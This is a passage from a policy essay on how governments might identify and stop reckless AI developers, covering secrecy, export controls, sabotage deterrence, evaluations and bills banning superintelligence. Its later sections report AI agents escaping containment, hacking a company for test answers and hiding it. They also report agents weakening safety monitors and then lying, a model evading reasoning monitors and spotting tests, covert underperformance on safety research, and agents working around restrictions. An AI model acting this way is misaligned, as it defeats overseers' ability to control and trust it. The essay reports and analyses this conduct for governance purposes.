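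Journalists would have to worry about their own articles and about their sources. In 1979, a judge barred *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had relied on unclassified material. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Reporting on AI depends heavily on insiders, such as the anonymous employees who described Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models. If the law made information about dangerous models secret, those employees could face prosecution for telling the public that a model was dangerous.

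Ordinary users would be more exposed if dangerous training became possible on a few hundred chips, because inspectors would then want to know who rents even that many. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. An agency looking for would-be weapon makers might also want records of what people ask AI models, which would reveal much more than these customer records.

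Surveillance for one purpose can easily serve another. US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and messages from Americans end up in the same database. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched this database more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021, including searches for protesters and donors to a congressional campaign. Better rules helped. After the FBI changed its procedures, for example by no longer having agents search this data by default, its searches for Americans fell by more than 90% in a year.

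### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government's "Super Intelligence Force" could, in principle, bring several of these powers together. President Trump announced it on social media on 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

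The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump gave the task force the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect American lives, but described no specific actions or oversight. He also said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

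The task force does not automatically have the power to stop a developer. The director of national intelligence coordinates spy agencies and cannot order a private company to close a data centre. But the members bring the powers of their own offices. The intelligence agencies can gather secret evidence about a developer, and the Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies and take them to court. Officials who meet regularly to discuss AI could agree to put pressure on a company through several agencies at once. They could also catch a real danger that one agency alone would have missed.

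The aims conflict because a body responsible for keeping America ahead has a reason to overlook carelessness at a leading American company and to find fault with one that wants to slow down. Unless the government publishes its powers and procedures, outsiders will have trouble telling which aim prevailed in a particular case.

### Powers that governments already hold

Supporters of a safety law can reply that officials already have power over developers without one, through their control of exports, contracts, patents and secrets. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, and in 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same law to remove a developer's restrictions. Congress wrote none of these laws with frontier AI in mind, so officials have to stretch them to cover it, and nobody can be sure in advance how far they will go.

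A narrow law could be safer. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model only if independent tests show an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas covered by the mandatory testing he proposes. He also wants protection against political favouritism, and has proposed that anyone facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's. A small open-source project might need that help, though a company like Anthropic hardly would.

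The two supply-chain laws offer some support for the idea that wording matters. The law in Lin's case concerns what an "adversary" might do to "subvert" a system, whereas the law before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" one. The narrower wording gave Lin more limits to enforce. But wording doesn't fully explain the rulings, because Henderson reached the same conclusion as Lin under the looser law, and Lin's free speech ruling didn't depend on either law.

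Officials could also use older laws to get around a new one unless Congress prevented it. Congress tried something like this in 1978, when it made a new surveillance law the only lawful way to wiretap people inside the country for foreign intelligence, normally with a court's approval. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised wiretaps without that approval, and the public did not find out for four years. Even so, once the programme came to light, critics had a definite rule to cite, which Anthropic lacked when it received the order on Fable 5.

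## Would the power be used to hold down foreign rivals?

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court, but a foreign government that loses access to American chips, or whose data centre breaks down for unknown reasons, has no court that can make the United States explain itself. It has to guess why this happened and will probably assume the worst.

It is hard to guess whether the power would be used this way, because the same act often serves both safety and national advantage. If the US government stops a careless Chinese AI project, it removes a danger to everyone and weakens its main competitor. An official who cared only about the danger could not prove it, since an official who cared only about winning would do the same thing and give the same explanation. Some American policy advice openly combines the two aims. CAIS AF, the action fund of the Center for AI Safety, advised the Trump administration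 to deter rivals from high-risk AI projects, tighten controls on chips and keep America's edge in the AI race. Someone can sincerely want all of these, but a reader in Beijing would notice that each one leaves the United States further ahead.

A restriction would be more convincing as a safety measure if it also bound the state that imposed it, or if it depended on how careful the target was. American chip controls do neither, so a Chinese developer with excellent safety practices faces the same restrictions as a reckless one.

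Commercial motives have also played a part. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, then let them resume three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. A government that thought these chips might help cause a catastrophe would be unlikely to allow their sale in return for a share of the revenue. When Congress took up stricter controls in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

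### A coalition of democracies

In the June 2026 essay that proposed a coalition of democracies, Amodei argues that powerful AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government could have millions of these AIs work on weapons or military strategy. A country three years behind might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Amodei also fears that AI could make repression permanent. If he is right, it matters a great deal which governments get powerful AI first.

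The coalition's members would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, and defend one another against attacks with AI. Each country would keep its sovereignty but would have to reject AI-powered repression. As membership became more valuable, less democratic countries might accept the conditions to join. Amodei hopes that every country will eventually do so, but he wants democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" any regimes that refuse.

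The offer of membership makes the plan more than an attempt to hold rivals down. But the Chinese government relies on surveillance and censorship to stay in power, so it would probably see the conditions as a demand for regime change. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". That's fair, but less damning than it sounds, because the Cold War ended without a direct war between the superpowers, though they came close more than once.

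The coalition could also have trouble with its strongest member, the United States. After the US government's treatment of Anthropic, smaller members might wonder how it would treat a disobedient ally. They would have little leverage unless they controlled part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does.

### Chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has been closing gaps in the rules since. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms might have been buying chips through this gap for 18 months, and that Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed.

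A 132-page rule followed in November. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that the rule aims to keep companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from training advanced models in data centres elsewhere. It also requires new licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). An effort to restrain one rival has therefore already restricted chip sales to five non-rival countries.

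Congress may soon go further. In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
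- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, and would give allies 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

Congress had not passed the bills by 4 December. The government still allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, although Nvidia had stopped selling it to China.

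The existing controls leak. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Allies are also resisting. Dutch members of parliament urged their government to oppose the MATCH Act and defend the country's right to set its own export policy (凤凰网, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026, in Chinese). ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, expects a blockade to speed up China's own toolmaking. The company has an interest in saying so, since about a fifth of its revenue this year comes from China. But the prediction is plausible, because a Chinese factory that can't buy foreign machines has to buy domestic ones.

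### Threatening to sabotage the winner

Export controls slow a rival down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a country gets close to superintelligence anyway, its rivals will threaten sabotage. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

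Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence. If it keeps control of the AI, it might be able to disarm China. If it loses control, the AI might kill people in China as well as America. Either way, China has a strong reason to sabotage the project, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should expect to complete a bid for dominance.

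A state might start its sabotage with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the argument partly as a forecast of what great powers will do. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend ways to make the stand-off less likely to end in war, such as discussing red lines in advance and allowing inspections. Unlike Amodei's coalition, the arrangement would restrain the United States as much as China, which counts in its favour for anyone worried about entrenched power. It would do less for smaller countries, because they could not threaten effective sabotage, and the two superpowers might restrain them but not each other.

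### Would the threat work?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, checks the plan against the usual conditions for deterrence. One condition is a red line that the other side can tell has been crossed. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs develop their successors without human help. But AI is taking over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A spy would struggle to tell when the developer had crossed it, since even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that states would need a credible threat to obtain them, and the threat would not be credible without inspections.

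AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises a similar objection about what rivals can see. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable red line and retaliation is very likely.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. If an attacker destroyed 11% of the chips in a training cluster, a 90-day run would take about 101 days. An attacker could corrupt the model instead, but the developer could restore an earlier saved copy. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other secretly, and both still made progress, but more slowly. To stop a determined rival, a state might have to threaten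 something more valuable than the project, such as the rival's power grid, which brings the state closer to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics blame MAIM for tensions that any race to superintelligence would create. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, leaving time to react. They also think deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly where that threshold lies. On delay, they argue that a rival that had to protect its project would have fewer resources for research, and one that refused all talks and inspections would reveal its intentions.

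The reply about delay is fairly convincing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also says deterrence could slow both sides, though it doubts this could lead to a permanent halt. It warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain.

The reply about red lines is weaker. Everyone would notice a nationwide power cut, even if nobody knew beforehand how large a cut would start a war, but a laboratory that went from 90% to 100% automated research might look the same from outside. A government that wrongly concluded that a laboratory had crossed the line would attack it by mistake, with cyberweapons or bombs.

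### Self-defence and preventive war

Other critics have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They compare sabotage to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme.

Just-war theorists usually use "preemptive" more narrowly, for force used against an attack that is about to happen. They call force "preventive" when it is used against a danger that may develop later. The classic test for preemption comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

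The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but most reject preventive war. If a state were allowed to attack over a danger that might arise in ten years, it could nearly always find such a danger, and its neighbours would have a reason to attack it first.

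The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a looser test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). A state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to do harm and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. A foreign AI project might meet the last condition. But a careless developer doesn't intend harm, and training a model is not in itself preparation for an attack. Bombing its data centre would therefore usually count as preventive war, even if the danger were real.

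Export controls are not force. Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. Many lawyers would say it violates the target's sovereignty but would probably not call it an armed attack unless it did damage comparable to a physical weapon's.

### Two attacks on Iraq

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of preventive strikes often call the raid a success because Iraq never built a nuclear bomb.

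The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources, reached a more mixed verdict in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no real weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started one in secret. Without the reactor, Iraqi scientists had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult but easier to hide. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

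Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the nuclear programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid. But Hamza is a poor witness, because in 2002 he warned the US Senate about an Iraqi nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. Saddam might also have sought a bomb anyway and reached it sooner with the reactor. Even on Braut-Hegghammer's account, the raid gave Israel more time, though it also made Iraq a more determined enemy and harder to watch.

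In March 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Their main justification was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and no longer had significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. More than 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

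In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that the analysts' mistaken conclusion rested less on specific evidence than on how plausible it seemed. Saddam had built such weapons before and had obstructed inspectors, so when the analysts found few signs of weapons, they concluded that he was hiding them well. Saddam was unclear partly because he wanted to keep Iran guessing.

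An AI developer could fall into the same trap. If it hid its data centres for fear of attack, its secrecy would look like evidence that it was building something dangerous.

### Hide, disperse, hurry or retaliate

A rival that expects someone to stop it can try to hide its work. Frontier data centres are hard to hide because they need enormous amounts of power and give off a lot of heat. It is easier to hide what the chips are doing, for example by training a military model in a commercial data centre. But secrecy makes faults harder to catch, as Kokotajlo warned.

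A developer can make a project harder to stop by renting chips in several countries, which the November rule is meant to prevent, or by dividing a training run among smaller sites. This wastes some computing power, but no single raid can then end the project. Dispersal also makes the project harder to inspect if the two sides later reach an agreement.

Hurrying is often the easiest response. Chinese companies bought so many chip-making machines before Dutch controls tightened that their share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled in 2023. The MATCH Act's 150-day period could lead to another rush. Under MAIM, a developer close to the red line might be tempted to skip tests and cross it before anyone could react.

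The rival can also retaliate. In October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that factories need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend their new rules for a year. The most serious retaliation would involve Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China can't buy those chips, it has less to lose from a war that stops their production.

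The enforcer hopes that the rival will give in, as Libya did when it abandoned its nuclear programme in December 2003. But rebels with NATO air support overthrew the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, eight years later, which may discourage others from giving in.

These responses can cancel out the benefit of prevention. Suppose a rival's project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an attempt to stop it has a 60% chance of success. If the attempt fails, the rival carries on secretly and in more of a hurry, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 40%. The attempt still reduces the overall danger to

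0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%.

But if it also has a 5% chance of starting an equally terrible war, the total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16 ≈ 0.20, or about 20%,

and the enforcer has gained nothing. With any greater risk of war, it would have made things worse. Export controls do better than bombs on this reckoning because they are less likely to start a war, and because even a hidden data centre needs chips. Force looks worst against a nuclear-armed rival that can rebuild out of sight.

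### The case for denying chips anyway

None of this makes a rival's project safe. A government that punishes people for reporting bad news may not hear about a dangerous fault until it is too late. A repressive government could also use powerful AI to watch its whole population and deal with dissent automatically, which would take large numbers of chips. Denying it those chips could therefore protect its citizens, even if Washington's motives were partly selfish.

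A larger lead could also give developers more time to be careful. If American developers were a year ahead of China, they could stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault and still be ahead, which they could not do with a two-month lead.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) doubts that such leads last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That figure is more than a year old, and test scores can converge even when one country has far more chips. Amodei considers export controls a major reason for America's lead, and they may well have kept the gap larger than it would otherwise be.

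A lead over China makes AI safer only if American developers use the time for safety work. An American company can't safely stop for six months if another American company is three months behind it, however far behind China is. Supporters of denial who want time for caution therefore also need a way to slow developers at home. If the United States cut off China's chips and then raced ahead at full speed, Beijing would conclude that the aim was to hold China down rather than to make time for caution.

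## Can anyone tell which developer is reckless?

To stop only reckless developers, at home or abroad, a government would need a test that identifies them. The test would have to measure both the danger of a project and the developer's precautions. Most available tests measure only the danger, usually through a proxy that is easier to count. They can help an enforcer decide whom to watch, but none is yet enough by itself to justify stopping a developer.

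### Counting the computation

Current law relies heavily on compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk under the EU law but is not a frontier model under California's. Exceeding these thresholds only brings duties, such as reporting serious incidents, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training above a much lower threshold.

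A regulator who wants to act early can estimate a training run's computation before it starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run. But a large training run isn't necessarily a careless one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, chose that figure as a rough way to capture the next generation of models. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers who are far from the frontier.

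A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations also misses some developers it should catch. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, would work less well as developers found other ways to improve their models. Progress in 2026 has contradicted Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but the warning about the laws still holds.

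A developer near the line can benefit from how the law counts. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later training makes up 15% of the total. The total is then

9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁶,

so the model crosses the American threshold only if the law includes later training, as California's does. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. Another model may have spent a great deal of computation writing the training text, or a run may have failed halfway and started again. A developer could shift work into whatever category the law leaves out, and inspectors would need to understand its training methods in detail to catch it.

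### Limits by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed measuring the result of pretraining instead of its inputs, using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely words. If the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower scores are better, and developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

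In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) published the company's perplexity scores on 22 November and argued that developers should use the measure for shared safety standards. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity to set their proposed limits on superintelligence. One advantage is that the score reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so a developer can't avoid a limit based on it merely by training more efficiently.

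According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to argue about where a limit should be.

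Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what the penalty for cheating would be, though they wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind.

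Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them. The measure misses what models learn through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. Developers can move the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a cap could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary includes these figures for OpenAI's models:

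| Model | Loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic may have reasons to prefer another measure, but this evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. Mowshowitz still wants every company to publish its scores, because the trend within one company is informative even when scores cannot be compared between companies.

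Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on a standard index, while the best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, and developers under a cap would presumably put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

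Cheating would be easy because a developer would want a bad score, and it is much simpler to make a model worse at a test than better. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct words zero probability, but it could be as capable as any other model. An independent tester with a secret collection of text could catch crude tricks, but OpenAI and Anthropic currently each use their own code as the test.

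### Testing what a model can do

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are more direct. The tester gives the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network or planning the steps to make a virus, and sees how far it gets. This can reveal a danger that the size of the training run would not. But it still reveals little about the developer's precautions, because a company that keeps a dangerous model under heavy guard gets the same score as one that leaves it on a poorly protected server.

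A low test score may understate what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that models like o1 do better when they have more time to think, so a test that uses little computing power can miss what a user who can afford more could get out of them. The software around the model also affects its score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results from ARC Prize that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. A developer that wanted to look harmless could test its model with the weaker set-up.

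The model's own behaviour may also make a test less reliable, even if the developer does nothing to distort it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz also quoted that month, reports more signs that the model recognised evaluations. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model can recognise a test, good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

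A model also doesn't always perform as well as it can on a test. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks that OpenAI presented as capabilities research, but only about 10% on matched tasks presented as safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The study didn't test weapons-making, but an enforcer that relies on tests of that ability has to assume that the model is performing as well as it can.

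Some dangers have no accepted test. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's June plan for a federal law line by line and found no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The plan left a government centre to develop the methods later with the companies it would be measuring. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, a developer could go ahead as if it had passed the test.

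Even a good test would often flag the wrong developers, because most projects are probably not about to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 200 models, it would flag about 9 dangerous ones and 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to a closer inspection, but much less so if it closes the company.

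### Auditing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead of the model. Their rules would apply to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Regulators would look at everything such a company does, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. This approach comes closest to measuring recklessness because auditors can examine precautions directly, such as by checking who may overrule a safety team and whether anyone reads a monitoring system's alerts.

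A spending threshold would miss a small laboratory that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. An auditor with a checklist might fail a developer with sound but unusual precautions and pass one that drops its excellent-looking procedures when a deadline approaches.

Khan notes that, under OpenAI's plan, auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The easiest way to pass such an audit is to promise very little. A developer that promises to test its models every month fails if it misses a month, while one that promises to test them "where appropriate" can hardly fail. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum standards for all developers, but it would need to know which precautions work.

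It also matters who pays the evaluators. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, a safety organisation with independent standards and long experience of testing how products fail.

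### Counting the accidents

An enforcer that instead used past accidents to identify reckless developers would, in 2026, have picked out companies that call themselves careful.

In July, the public learned that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

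By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. On 20 October, it described two more in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic made similar admissions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam but, according to The Business Times, called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall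 impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases show that good intentions don't prevent failures, but not that OpenAI and Anthropic are more careless than developers that have published nothing. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year, detects 90% of them and reports all 18 it detects. Another has 60, detects 20% and reports half of those, or 6. Judged by its reports, the second company looks three times as safe, though it had three times as many incidents. If the enforcer punished companies for the number of incidents they reported, the first would have a reason to look less carefully.

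Public incident databases don't show which developer is reckless, because they depend on what reaches the press. The OECD's automated incident monitor has an entry for the announcement of a bill (OECD, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development*, 2026), so a count of its entries is partly a count of news stories.

Mandatory reporting would help if the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than the penalty for having one. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, supports requiring developers to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models break through. Under a related arrangement in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension. Companies can't report incidents they never notice, so inspectors could stage a harmless escape and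 time how long the company takes to respond. The delay would be a better measure of its precautions than the number of incidents it has reported.

### Banning what nobody has defined

The tests all depend on the enforcer knowing what it is looking for. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, shows how much depends on the definition. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

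The first definition doesn't specify which humans or how many tasks. Current models already beat most people at translation, programming and mathematics, so a prosecutor could plausibly argue that every frontier developer has built a superintelligence. *Reason* made this complaint in a November 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, another Senate bill is narrower because it also requires that the AI can work on its own for long periods in open-ended settings and could potentially modify itself to get around human control. But the bill defines "adverse AI incident" very broadly, to include major harm to labour markets or economic competition, so a safe product could cause such an incident through commercial success.

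*Reason* reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The sponsors' examples of dangerous capabilities include subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Both are reasonable worries, but a model that can attack a network without permission has much the same skills as one that tests a network with its owner's consent. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to resist shutdown so that they can study how to prevent it, and under the bill that model might be illegal. Developers might also avoid testing their own models for such traits, because finding one would produce evidence against them.

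Recursive self-improvement is even harder to define. Lorica asks whether it would count if a programmer used a coding agent to improve a training process, or if the agent ran the experiments and picked the best result. OpenAI has used the term in two ways. In June, in the plan that Khan examined, it reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems and described it as AI speeding up AI development. In September, Lehane wrote that AI was already speeding up AI research but that this "is not recursive self-improvement", because people were still in charge. A ban that used the June definition would probably put every frontier developer in breach of the law, while one that used the September definition would apply to nobody until AI systems were producing their own successors without human help, when it might be too late to intervene.

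That is a good argument for a broad definition. Sanders and Casar say that companies are already losing control of their models, and point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. They also say that people have recently used AI to create new viruses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all promised at some point to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but the sponsors think none has taken meaningful steps to honor that promise. Such companies could design around a narrow definition, as they can with compute thresholds, and Congress might need years to close each gap.

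But if almost every frontier developer fits the definition, officials can choose whom to prosecute. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Congress could reduce the danger of selective prosecution by using the broad definition only to decide whom inspectors may examine. It could then use a much narrower definition, tied to specific test results, to decide whom to shut down or send to prison.

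## How do the costs of stopping the wrong developer compare with missing a dangerous one?

Even with good tests and a narrow definition, an enforcer would face doubtful cases and have to decide how sure to be before stopping a developer. That depends on whether stopping the wrong developer is worse than missing a dangerous one. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a paper about cold fusion, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how two institutions handle this problem. An emergency room examines many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. A criminal court would rather let some guilty people go than convict an innocent person.

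If an enforcer misses a dangerous developer, people may die. If it stops the wrong one, it penalises somebody who would have done no harm. It may also gain power from its mistakes, which a doctor normally doesn't.
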